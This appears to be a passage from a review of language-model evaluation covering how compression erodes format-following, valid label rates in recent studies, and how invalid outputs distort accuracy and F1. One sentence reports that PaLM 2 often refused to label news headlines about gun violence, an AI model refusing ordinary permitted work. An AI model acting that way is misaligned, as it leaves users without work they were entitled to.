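Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions, where GPTQ loses three times as many points as AWQ despite having better perplexity. The rank correlation between perplexity and numerical loss in this table is still 0.83, and the two pruned models have the worst perplexity and the largest numerical losses. But perplexity is a poor guide for choosing between methods that do little damage, which engineers often have to do.

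In the same table, GPTQ raised perplexity by 0.27 and lowered the score on numerical questions by 5.5 points. The spectral edit raised perplexity by only 0.22 but lowered the reasoning score by 27.4 points. The benchmarks differ, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but a small rise in perplexity doesn't guarantee a small loss elsewhere.

These classification results don't show whether the compressed models would still write a valid label, because Ye and colleagues used rank classification, which always returns an allowed label. For the numerical questions, the models had to write out their answers. The most damaged pruned model hit the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of these, compared with fewer than 4% for uncompressed models, and the outputs that hit the limit were mostly repetitive or off track. Performance on the numerical questions may therefore have dropped more partly because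 they required writing.

The researchers hand-sorted 1,131 errors that GPTQ and SparseGPT had introduced on two of the numerical tests. Only 32 (3%) were format errors in the narrow sense, while about two thirds were errors of reasoning or arithmetic. A language model judged these answers and accepted equivalent ways of writing a number, so a strict parser would have counted more format errors.

Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, looked at the link between perplexity and accuracy one benchmark at a time. The experiments compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. The strength of the correlation varied widely:

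| Benchmark | Correlation of perplexity with accuracy |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.77 |
| PIQA | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 |

Xu attributes much of this to how the benchmarks are scored. On HellaSwag, the software adds up the log probabilities of every token in each possible ending, a calculation closely related to perplexity. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it compares the probabilities of single tokens. On WinoGrande, it also scores whole sequences, but the benchmark's developers removed questions that a model could answer from surface word statistics, which weakens the link with fluency.

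BoolQ is the benchmark most like a labelling task, but its accuracy can stay the same while perplexity rises. In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, and compression cuts these to 0.06 and 0.03. "Yes" is still more likely than "no", so accuracy doesn't change, but perplexity on the word "yes" rises from 1.7 to 16.7. The other 91% of the probability is now on words outside the label set, so the model would probably write something invalid. Neither BoolQ accuracy nor perplexity on ordinary text would necessarily reveal this, but a valid label rate would.

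### Comparing rates of decline

To say that one ability fails before another, we need to compare losses on different scales. A model that guesses on a four-option test still scores about 25%, while a model that guesses on GSM8K scores close to zero. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, correct for this by measuring how much of the score above chance survives. If $a_0$ is the original accuracy, $a_d$ the accuracy after damage and $\kappa$ the chance level, then

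$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_d - \kappa}{a_0 - \kappa}$$

The correction matters for the pruning results. Here it is applied to the models that Salim and colleagues pruned with math problems, with chance set at 0.25 for the knowledge tests and zero for IFEval.

| Share pruned | Knowledge kept, uncorrected | Knowledge kept, corrected | IFEval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| 30% | 73% | 51% | 71% |
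| 50% | 54% | 15% | 40% |

With the correction, knowledge falls further than IFEval at every pruning level, whereas without it IFEval has fallen further by 50% pruning. IFEval's true floor is above zero, since a broken output can obey some instructions by accident, such as a ban on commas. But even if the floor were 0.2, the model would have kept 61% of its IFEval score at 30% pruning and 19% at 50%, still more than it kept of its knowledge score. This doesn't overturn the headline experiment, where IFEval fell faster, to 55% of its original score at 30% pruning. But it does make "retaining over half the original accuracy" weak evidence of robustness on multiple-choice tests.

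Wang and Bagci rechecked 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, correcting for chance or comparing tasks in the same answer format. In nine of them, the difference between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed. In one study of long prompts, Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, so math looked more fragile. After correction, it had lost 48% of its GSM8K score and 70% of its MMLU score.

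One benchmark's score can also fall before another's because it is more sensitive to damage. IFEval scores both individual instructions and whole prompts, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes, and a model passes a prompt only if it obeys every instruction in it. Suppose a prompt has three instructions and damage lowers the chance of obeying each from 95% to 80%. If the model obeys or fails each one independently, its chance of passing the prompt drops from 86% to 51%. For a JSON schema with ten independent requirements and the same chance of meeting each, it drops from 60% to 11%. The same damage therefore looks much worse on the JSON test than in the score for single instructions. Ning and colleagues compared more than 35 versions of six models and found that compressed models usually kept more of their score for single instructions than for whole prompts.

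### Choosing an answer, writing it and formatting it

Wang and Bagci tested how much the answer format matters. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways, ranging from random noise to standard compression. Each model faced the same 16 tasks in four formats. In one, the software compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In the other three, the model had to write the answer alone, put it in a JSON object, or write it twice, separated by a comma.

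They described each decline with a simple formula:

$$\text{share kept} = e^{-nh}$$

Here $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the fragility of a task in a given format. Under random damage, the typical $n$ for a bare answer was 1.5 times as large as when the software compared probabilities. It was 2.5 times as large for JSON and 8 times as large for writing the answer twice. So damage that leaves 90% of the score when the software compares probabilities would leave about 85% for a bare answer, 77% for JSON and 43% for writing the answer twice.

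This is a plausible reason for some of the order that Salim and colleagues found. IFEval and JSONSchemaBench require the model to write. Most of the knowledge tests, under the default settings of the software they used, only compare probabilities, and so do BLiMP and perplexity. Scores fell first on the tests that required writing in a prescribed form. *UniComp* (2026), another compression study with a similar imbalance, reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score under Wanda pruning but only 40% of its reasoning score. Its knowledge tests were multiple choice.

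The four-format experiment also gives the clearest evidence that a model can stop following a format while still producing the correct answer. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the doubled-answer format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the correct answer. When a model failed an item in this format, it answered the same item correctly in the bare format 69% of the time. The reverse happened only 1% to 4% of the time.

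The risk to a label format therefore depends on how much structure it requires. Only 0.2% of errors on bare answers were template errors, so a prompt that asks for a single word may show little loss of validity until the damage is severe. Shan and Mueller's eight-line lists give the model more chances to break the format. We can't infer from a drop in IFEval or JSON validity how far the valid label rate would fall for either prompt, because both benchmarks test a much wider range of requirements.

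IFEval doesn't have a fixed place in the order of failure either. Wang and Bagci tested it alongside math reasoning, coding and function calling, all of which need longer outputs than the main tasks. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept their position across kinds of damage, below the 75% threshold the researchers had set in advance for a stable order.

Pruning can even raise a model's instruction-following score. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the layers of two small Llama-3.2 models and found that their IFEval scores rose by 4.8 and 3.7 points at one setting, while perplexity and scores on MMLU and GSM8K got worse. These gains are 46% and 39% of the original scores, so both models started at only about 10 points. Because they could hardly follow instructions before pruning, the result is weak evidence about models that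 can.

Wang and Bagci also tested three ways to detect lost knowledge without a set of correct answers: the rise in template failures on the doubled answer, the change in log probability on a fixed text (perplexity in another form), and the shift in next-token probabilities on that text. They fitted each measure on seven models and used it to predict the loss of content in the eighth. None worked well, and the best explained at most 38% of the variation. The damaged models' errors were mostly fluent answers in the requested form.

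## How often do models break a label format today?

Undamaged models break label formats too. Recent instruction-tuned models usually give an allowed label more than 94% of the time when the prompt asks for one label and the parser allows extra text. The rate can be much lower when the scoring rule is strict, the label is part of a larger structure, or the prompt uses Roman numerals as labels. Rates in tests published in 2025 and 2026 range from 0% to 100%.

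### Recent rates for single labels

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that 98.49% of outputs were valid. The 32 models read short stories and rated a character's responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or no. The prompts asked for the label in a LaTeX box, but if the parser found no usable box, it took the last label word anywhere in the output. Because "no" and "high" are common words, this rule can accept an output in which the model never chose a label.

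A high overall rate can also hide one very unreliable model. If 98.49% is the average over all 32 models, one could have a rate of only 52% while the other 31 are perfect.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (July 2026) had an outlier of this kind among its 21 runs. In each run, a model read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose which of ten values, such as Security or Tradition, each text expressed. The answer had to be a JSON object with three ranked choices and a short reason, but the validity rate covers only the first choice. Phi-3-Medium, a Microsoft model from 2024, gave a valid first choice for 57.7% of the texts. The next lowest rate was 94.8%. The researchers left Phi-3-Medium out of their analysis of which values models confuse, and any cut-off between 57.7% and 94.8% would have excluded only that run.

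### Labels inside a larger structure

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models answered each question in three steps. They listed the people, places and organisations in the question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence level. Each step had its own schema, which set the required fields, the maximum length of each text and the permitted form of identifiers. A program checked every output and sent failures back with an error message, up to three times.

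| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Malformed or overlong identifier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Malformed or overlong identifier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Malformed or overlong identifier |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | Malformed or overlong identifier |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copy of the schema instead of an answer |
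| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON |

Three fields each required a label from a fixed list: entity type, question type and confidence level (low, medium or high). Of the 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts, only 8 (0.7%) were mainly due to a label outside the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced four, GPT-4o three and GPT-5.6 Terra one.

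The checking program stopped at code fences, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code, so it could have missed more values outside the list. Verma removed the fences from 681 failed outputs and checked them again. Of these, 327 passed, and the other 354 had texts that were too long, bad identifiers or, in one case, a missing field. None had a value outside the list as its main fault.

We can estimate from these counts how often the models would have failed on labels alone. A lenient parser could still find the label in an output with a code fence or an overlong text, but not in a copied schema or an empty output. The copied schemas, the empty outputs and the 8 values outside the allowed set add up to about 47 attempts without an allowed label. That is 1% to 2% of the attempts that called for a label, compared with an overall failure rate of 28%.

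The overall failure rate depends heavily on how strict the schema is. When Verma rechecked the same stored outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against a version of the schema with higher length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

Haiku's failures are easy to repair, but they were still failures to follow instructions. The prompt prohibited code fences, and Haiku used one in all 475 of its first attempts. After one error message, about half of its second attempts passed, and from the third attempt on it never used a fence. Newer models don't always follow the format better. Claude Sonnet 5 failed more often than Sonnet 4.6 because it used code fences, which Sonnet 4.6 never did.

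### Why did a medical model give no valid answers?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, found much lower rates. They gave 24 models the studies behind 100 published reviews of medical treatments and asked 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions, typically whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. Each model had to give its reasoning, then a full answer with citations, and finally one of five labels: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect.

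OpenBioLLM 8B, a model trained on medical text, gave no valid answers. Seven other models gave valid answers less than 60% of the time, and only two versions of Llama 3.3 70B reached 100%.

All four medical models in the test scored below 60%, compared with four of the 20 general models, so medical training is an obvious possible cause. Comparing each medical model with the general model it was built from also helps test this.

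| Medical model (all below 60%) | General counterpart | Was the counterpart below 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3.0 8B | Yes |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3.0 70B | No |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | No |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | No |

In three of the four pairs, only the medical model had a low rate, so the extra training probably weakened format following. The extra training can't explain the other low rates, those of Llama 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and both Llama 4 models. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters.

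The scoring rule may account for some of the invalid answers. The program converted the final answer to lower case, removed the spaces around it and required an exact match with one of the five labels. Polzak and colleagues don't report results from a more lenient parser, so we can't tell how many of the invalid answers contained a clear label.

Long inputs are a third possible cause. The format instructions came before the question and the studies, so thousands of tokens could separate them from the start of the model's answer. OpenBioLLM could also read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the software had to feed it longer inputs in pieces.

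A second version of the test supports this explanation. The models first summarised each study and then answered from the summaries, under the same instructions for the final answer. OpenBioLLM 8B, which had given no valid answers in the first version, now got some right, so it could write an allowed label. The second version also told the models to act as the author of a systematic review, which may have helped. The 0% was measured with one prompt, one way of feeding in the studies and one scoring rule, so it doesn't show that the model was unable to follow a label format.

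### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Even the choice of labels can change the rate. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions with the options marked A, B, C, with 1, 2, 3 or with I, II, III. They told the models to respond with only the label and scored the answers by exact match.

The table shows average results on MMLU-Pro. Lim and Lim call the valid label rate "label fidelity".

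| Labels | Valid, no examples | Valid, three examples | Accuracy, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 98.8% | 99.4% | 35.5% |
| Letters | 51.2% | 58.2% | 22.3% |
| Roman numerals | 44.1% | 56.1% | 20.2% |

Accuracy was also highest with numbers, as expected when every invalid answer counts as wrong. On the easier MMLU, it was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

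Many of the invalid answers were plain numbers. If numbers also count as valid when the prompt asks for letters, the average rate of valid answers rises from 51% to 78%, and the rate for Llama-3.1 8B rises from 15% to 91%. Exact matching therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these models wrote numbers instead of the requested letters. It isn't clear whether a "3" meant the third option or the content of an option, since many MMLU-Pro questions have numerical answers.

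The two Phi-3 models almost never gave an allowed letter, and accepting numbers made no difference. Yet Phi-3-Medium, the outlier in the study of values, gave an allowed number 88% of the time when the options were numbered. Its letter answers may have contained extra text that the exact-match rule rejected.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt had no statistically significant effect on the overall valid label rate, but large gains in some models were partly offset by losses in others. When the labels were letters, the rate rose from 15% to 79% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 16% to 71% for Llama-3.3 70B, but fell from 97% to 80% for Qwen2.5 14B.

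Removing the instruction also had mixed effects. In the 17 models tested this way, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.9 points with numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals, though the drop for letters was not statistically significant. The largest drop with letters was 36 points, for OLMo-2 32B. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 14.6 points higher without the instruction.

These figures need some caution. Lim and Lim tested every model only with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so compression may have caused some of the failures. The models with 70 billion or more parameters answered only about 600 MMLU-Pro questions each. Some results also contradict each other. Llama-3.3 70B reportedly answered 53.1% of the questions correctly with Roman numerals, but gave a valid Roman numeral only 16.5% of the time. Phi-3-Medium reportedly had 30.5% accuracy with letters, but a valid label rate of zero.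 Under exact matching, accuracy can't exceed the valid label rate, so at least one figure in each pair must be wrong. The broad advantage of numbers doesn't depend on these two models, but the result for any single model is less reliable.

### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the instructions can break the format while the labels stay almost the same. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the label, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words and three shorter phrases from the text. They wrote one prompt and three rewordings, and ran each three times.

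The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON from the output, for four of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

The researchers also extracted labels with a relaxed rule that didn't require valid JSON. By that rule, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same label under the original prompt and the first rewording for 94% of the news items, even though most of its outputs under the rewording were no longer valid JSON. Random variation can't explain the drop in valid JSON, because 98.4% of the items gave the same JSON result in all three runs of the original prompt.

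However, the rewordings were not quite equivalent. In the original prompt and the second rewording, the three phrases must be "a list". In the first and third rewordings, the field only has to contain three phrases. Qwen2.5-7B failed on those two, and in the published example it wrote the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. For this model, the cause may be the missing word "list" rather than a general sensitivity to phrasing. That doesn't explain the results for Llama-3-8B, which failed on the second rewording and did well on the third.

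Stricter measures give much lower rates for every model. All the prompts asked for JSON and nothing else, but no combination of model and prompt produced only JSON in more than 15.4% of outputs. The highest share of outputs that met every requirement, including the length and exact wording of the quotations, was 58%.

### What has changed since 2023

An earlier experiment shows which of these problems are new. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) collected 362,928 labels from three models available in June 2023, using up to 16 versions of the prompt for each of four tasks. Their parser searched the output for a single allowed label. The table shows the valid label rates for the prompts that asked for a label.

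| Task | Allowed labels | Falcon-7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 87.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 5 | 83.2% | 77.0% | 100% |
| Stance on a rumour | 4 | 71.9% | 97.4% | 99.98% |
| Framing of a news story | 9 | 83.3% | 19.1% | 99.9% |

GPT-3.5 hardly ever missed a plain label, so the best models had almost no room to improve on this kind of task. The clearest progress is among smaller open models. Falcon-7B gave a valid label 72% to 87% of the time. In the 2026 study of values, which used ten labels and a JSON format, 20 of the 21 runs reached at least 94.8%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differ and many of the newer models are larger than Falcon-7B.

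The typical failures have also changed. Falcon-7B sometimes ignored the task, and in one case answered a question about a rumour with "Mike Pence is a hypocrite." PaLM 2 often refused to label news headlines from coverage of gun violence. It also answered "negative" when the allowed labels were "very negative" and "somewhat negative". In Verma's tests of newer models, the usual faults were code fences, overlong texts and badly formed identifiers.

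In 2023, how often models gave a valid label already depended on the prompt. Shortening the sentiment prompt reduced PaLM 2's valid label rate from 96.0% to 73.6%. When the prompt asked for a numerical score for each label instead of the label itself, Falcon-7B's rate on rumours fell from 71.9% to 16.8%, and even GPT-3.5's fell from 99.9% to 88.4% on news framing. Many of those failures were arithmetic errors, such as scores that didn't add up to 1 as required.

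## What do invalid outputs do to accuracy and F1?

Invalid outputs lower a model's accuracy if the evaluator counts them as errors, and often inflate it if the evaluator leaves them out. This choice can change which of two models scores higher. The effect on F1 is harder to predict, because F1 also depends on the true classes of the examples that got invalid outputs.

### Accuracy and the valid label rate

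Suppose a test has $N$ items. The model gives a valid label for $V$ of them, and $C$ of those labels are correct. An invalid answer can't be correct, so

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{C}{V} = \text{valid label rate} \times \text{valid-only accuracy}$$

For the four film reviews in the first section, 75% of the answers were valid and 67% of the valid ones were correct, so strict accuracy was the product of the two, 50%.

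A model can therefore score higher than another on strict accuracy because it keeps to the format more often, even if its valid labels are less often correct. The two invented models below show how this happens.

| Model | Valid label rate | Valid-only accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 69.3% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64.0% |

If software acts on every answer without anyone checking it, A gives more correct labels. B may be better at the task itself, but we can't be sure, because the comparison leaves out a fifth of its answers. If its valid-only accuracy stayed the same, B would need a valid label rate of 86.6% to give as many correct labels as A.

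*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows a similar reversal in real results. It tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, using a format that let them decline to answer. Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of the questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite declined 0.7%. Kimi was more accurate on the questions each model answered (72.4% to 66.9%), but Gemini was more accurate on all questions (66.4% to 61.8%). Declining was allowed, so these were not invalid outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for invalid outputs.

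### Choosing a rule for invalid answers

If a model gives valid labels for 80 of 100 items and 60 of those labels are correct, its score depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 invalid answers.

| Treatment of the 20 invalid answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count them as errors | 60% |
| Multiply valid-only accuracy by the valid label rate | 60% |
| Ask the model once more, then count failures as errors | 72% |
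| Send them to a person who is right 95% of the time | 79% |

The retry figure assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be valid, and as likely to be correct, as the first.

Leaving out invalid answers usually does little harm when there are few of them. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six language models sort 300 patient messages into four levels of urgency, from self-care to emergency. They left unparsed answers out of F1 and the safety measures, but no model failed on more than 2.7% of the messages. Epstein also leaves out unparsed answers, and publishes the effect of counting them as wrong. Doing so would lower Claude Fable 5's score by 1.2 points to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points to 73.7%, level with GPT-5.6 Luna. Epstein records timeouts and rejected requests separately because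 they are faults of the service and don't show how the model formats its answers.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, count invalid answers as errors. They tested whether models can tell clear questions from ambiguous ones, and compared prompting with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The classifier always returns a class, so only the prompted models could lose points for invalid answers. Counting these as errors is fair for finding the method that works best in practice, but it makes a low score hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted without examples, had a macro-F1 of 33.6% on a test split evenly between clear and ambiguous questions. A model that gave every question the same label would score 33.3%, and a model with many invalid answers could score about the same. The valid label rate would distinguish the two cases.

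*LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot mismatches between mathematical ideas and their formal versions in the proof language Lean. It counts invalid outputs in the denominator of accuracy but excludes them from precision, recall and F1. Suppose a model gives valid answers on 60 of 100 items, 30 from each of the two classes, and gets 27 right in each class. Its accuracy is 54% and its F1 is 90%. Readers could easily forget that the accuracy covers all 100 items and the F1 only the 60 with valid answers.

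Retrying after an invalid output raises the valid label rate quickly. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being valid, the chance of getting a valid label is 96% within two attempts and 99.2% within three. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a question that produces an invalid output once will probably do so again. If the software always picks the most probable token, an identical prompt should produce the same answer. The rate after retries depends on both the model and the retry software, so anyone studying an edited model should record the first attempt separately.

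Another problem with rates per attempt is that every failure adds an attempt to the denominator. In Verma's tests of structured output, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on every first attempt, yet its failure rate per attempt was 66.1%. Verma adds that, for models that fail often, this link between failures and attempts can make the confidence interval narrower than the usual formula gives.

The evaluator also needs a rule for when the retries run out. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probability estimates, the software retries once and then records the answer as missing. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), where groups of models revise their estimates over many turns, the software reuses a model's previous estimate when the retries fail. This could make a failing model look steady, because a copied estimate never changes. In the clock-time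 task, reused estimates averaged at most 3.2% in any condition but reached 37.9% in one trial. The researchers left a model's own reused estimates out of their main summaries of that task, but putting them back changed none of the main classifications.

Zhou and Li also simulated sending difficult cases to a person. The software accepted a label when two models agreed, and passed disagreements and invalid outputs to a reviewer. Between 32% and 43% of the messages went to review, depending on the pair of models. For the best pair, macro-F1 rose to 0.708, from 0.464 for the better model alone. Zhou and Li assume the reviewer is always right, so an invalid output counts as a correct answer, and they call the result an upper bound. Under this rule, an invalid output takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't lower accuracy, so the share of cases sent to review should be reported with the score.

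### F1 and the extra "invalid" class

To calculate F1 for one label, the evaluator counts true positives (TP), items that the model correctly gave the label; false positives (FP), items that it wrongly gave the label; and false negatives (FN), items that should have had the label but didn't get it. The earlier formula based on precision and recall is equivalent to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

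When F1 is calculated, a wrong label adds a false negative for the correct label and a false positive for the label the model gave. An invalid answer that the evaluator counts as an error adds only the false negative. An invalid answer therefore lowers F1 less than a wrong label does, while both lower strict accuracy equally. Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and a model gets 80 of each right. If the other 40 answers are wrong labels, accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.80. If those 40 are invalid instead, accuracy is still 0.80, but macro-F1 is about 0.89.

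| The other 40 answers | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 80% | 0.80 |
| Invalid, counted as errors | 80% | 0.89 |
| Invalid, left out | 100% | 1.00 |

The result changes again if the scoring program treats "invalid" as a label. No item has "invalid" as its correct label, so its F1 is zero, and macro-F1 averages that zero with the other scores. With $K$ real labels, this multiplies macro-F1 by $K/(K+1)$. By default, the Python library scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in the data, so this happens if the evaluator stores invalid answers under a name such as "invalid".

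A single invalid answer causes the full drop in macro-F1 if the scoring program treats invalid answers as an extra class. Suppose a model gets 90 of the 100 positive reviews and 90 of the 100 negative ones right, for a macro-F1 of 0.90. If one of its correct answers becomes invalid, macro-F1 over the two real labels is still 0.90 after rounding, but over three classes it is 0.60, because the invalid class has an F1 of zero. With ten real labels, the extra class lowers the score by about 9% instead of a third. Evaluators can prevent this drop by giving the program the fixed list of allowed labels, so that invalid answers count as false negatives but don't form a class.

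A paper's description of its scoring rule may also be wrong. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had models sort 200 news articles into four topics. They write that an unparsed answer adds a false positive and a false negative to every class. In one test, the parser failed on 152 of Llama 3.3 70B's 200 answers, and they report a macro-F1 of 0.256. Under the rule they describe, the score couldn't have exceeded about 0.07 even if the other 48 answers were all correct, so their program presumably used the standard rule.

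### Two valid answers out of six

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* multiplies F1 by the share of valid answers:

$$\text{penalised } F_1 = F_1 \times (1 - \text{invalid output rate})$$

The study gave eight small models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. A threat can belong to several categories, so the test contains 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer is yes for 14 of them. The researchers used only six threats so that they could check every output by hand.

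One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it, is a small Llama model further trained on telecommunications text. With a few examples in the prompt and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it gave valid answers for only two of the six threats. On those two it had three true positives, one false positive and one false negative, for an F1 of 75%, the highest unpenalised F1 of the 26 configurations tested with greedy decoding. Because four of the six answers were invalid, the penalty reduces its F1 to 25%, the third lowest.

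Another way to correct the score is to count the categories the model missed. The two valid answers cover four of the 14 correct categories, so the other ten belong to the four threats with invalid answers. Adding them as false negatives gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{2 \times 3 + 1 + (1 + 10)} = \frac{6}{18} = 33.3\%$$

The penalty depends on how many answers were invalid, while the count depends on how many correct categories those answers missed. If the four threats had contained no correct categories, the count would have left F1 at 75%, but the penalty would still have cut it to 25%. The two methods would agree here only if the four threats had contained 16 correct categories instead of ten.

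The penalty is harsher whenever the correct categories are spread evenly over valid and invalid answers. Let $S$ be the number of categories the model selected, $P$ the number of correct categories in the whole test, and $v$ the share of valid answers. Counting the missed categories then multiplies the valid-only F1 by

$$\frac{S + vP}{S + P}$$

This is greater than $v$ whenever some answers are invalid and the model selected at least one category. An invalid answer lowers recall but not precision, because it adds no false positives, whereas the penalty reduces the whole score.

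The choice of correction for invalid outputs can change which of two models scores higher. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, prompted without examples and with its chat template, gave one invalid answer and had a penalised F1 of 51.6%, below the 53.8% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave no invalid answers in the same setting. But the invalid answer affected only one correct category, and counting that category as missed gives the smaller model an F1 of 60.5%, above the larger model's.

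Neither score is good evidence that the smaller model understands the threats, because it selected 29 of the 30 categories it could have selected across its valid answers. A program that selected every category for every threat would have an F1 of 56%. Only three of the 26 greedy configurations scored higher than that after the penalty.

With only six threats, the invalid rate is also very imprecise. Four invalid answers out of six give a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 90%. The researchers also ran Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it ten times on each threat with random sampling and combined the runs into one set of categories per threat. Its F1 over all six threats was 44.4%, so the 75% is weak evidence of how the model would do on other threats. The penalty also has a different meaning in the sampling test. The 44.4% already covers all 14 correct categories, but the researchers still multiplied it by the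 40% of individual runs that were valid, which gave 17.8%. That figure is a useful measure of reliability, but it isn't an estimate of F1 with the invalid answers counted as misses.

### Scoring the same documents both ways

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Four models classified 38,377 documents based on their text. The researchers tried one prompt without category definitions, one with definitions written for this collection, and one with general definitions.

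They first counted unparsed answers as errors, then repeated the comparisons without any document on which a model had failed under at least one prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher accuracy was with the second prompt than with the first.

| Model | Documents dropped | Invalid answers as errors | Documents dropped from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | +5.99 | +5.98 |
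| Llama 4 Maverick | 278 | +6.17 | +5.80 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 876 | +1.28 | +0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,771 | -2.40 | -2.90 |

When Larson and Leach dropped the unparsed documents, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by about three points on every prompt, and its prompts ranked in the same order. No comparison between prompts changed direction or lost statistical significance for any model. They conclude that Mistral's poor results with the second prompt came from how it classified documents, not from broken formatting.

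The sizes of the differences were less stable than their direction. Qwen's gain from the second prompt shrank by more than a third. Comparisons between models are even more sensitive to how invalid answers are treated, because the models failed at such different rates. On the first prompt, gpt-oss-20b led Mistral 7B by 7.7 points when invalid answers counted as errors. Excluding them would remove nine documents for gpt-oss-20b and hardly change its accuracy, but it would raise Mistral's by about three points and cut the lead to roughly five.

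Dropping a document for all three prompts keeps the comparison fair, since each prompt is then scored on the same documents, but it also discards some valid answers. If every answer to the 2,771 dropped documents had been wrong, removing them would have raised Mistral's accuracy on the first prompt by 4.4 points. The actual gain was about three points, so the researchers must also have discarded several hundred correct answers.

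The audit also includes a test in which an out-of-set label counts as a success. Larson and Leach gave the models 2,909 documents that fit none of the 16 categories, and added "none of the above" to the options. A model got credit for choosing that option or for inventing a category. Invented labels, most often "legal_document" and "educational_material", made up more than half of Mistral 7B's successes. A parser that accepted only the allowed labels would have marked the invented labels invalid.

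### When is it safe to leave invalid answers out?

Let $v$ be the valid label rate and $a_v$ the accuracy on valid answers. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy the model would have had on the remaining items if it had given a readable label for each. Its accuracy on the whole test would then be

$$a = v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_i$$

An evaluator who leaves out the invalid answers reports $a_v$, which differs from $a$ by $(1-v)(a_v - a_i)$. The difference is small if few answers are invalid, or if the model would have done about as well on those items as on the rest. For example, if 80% of answers are valid, accuracy on those is 75%, and accuracy on the others would have been 35%, then the true accuracy is 67% and the reported 75% is eight points too high.

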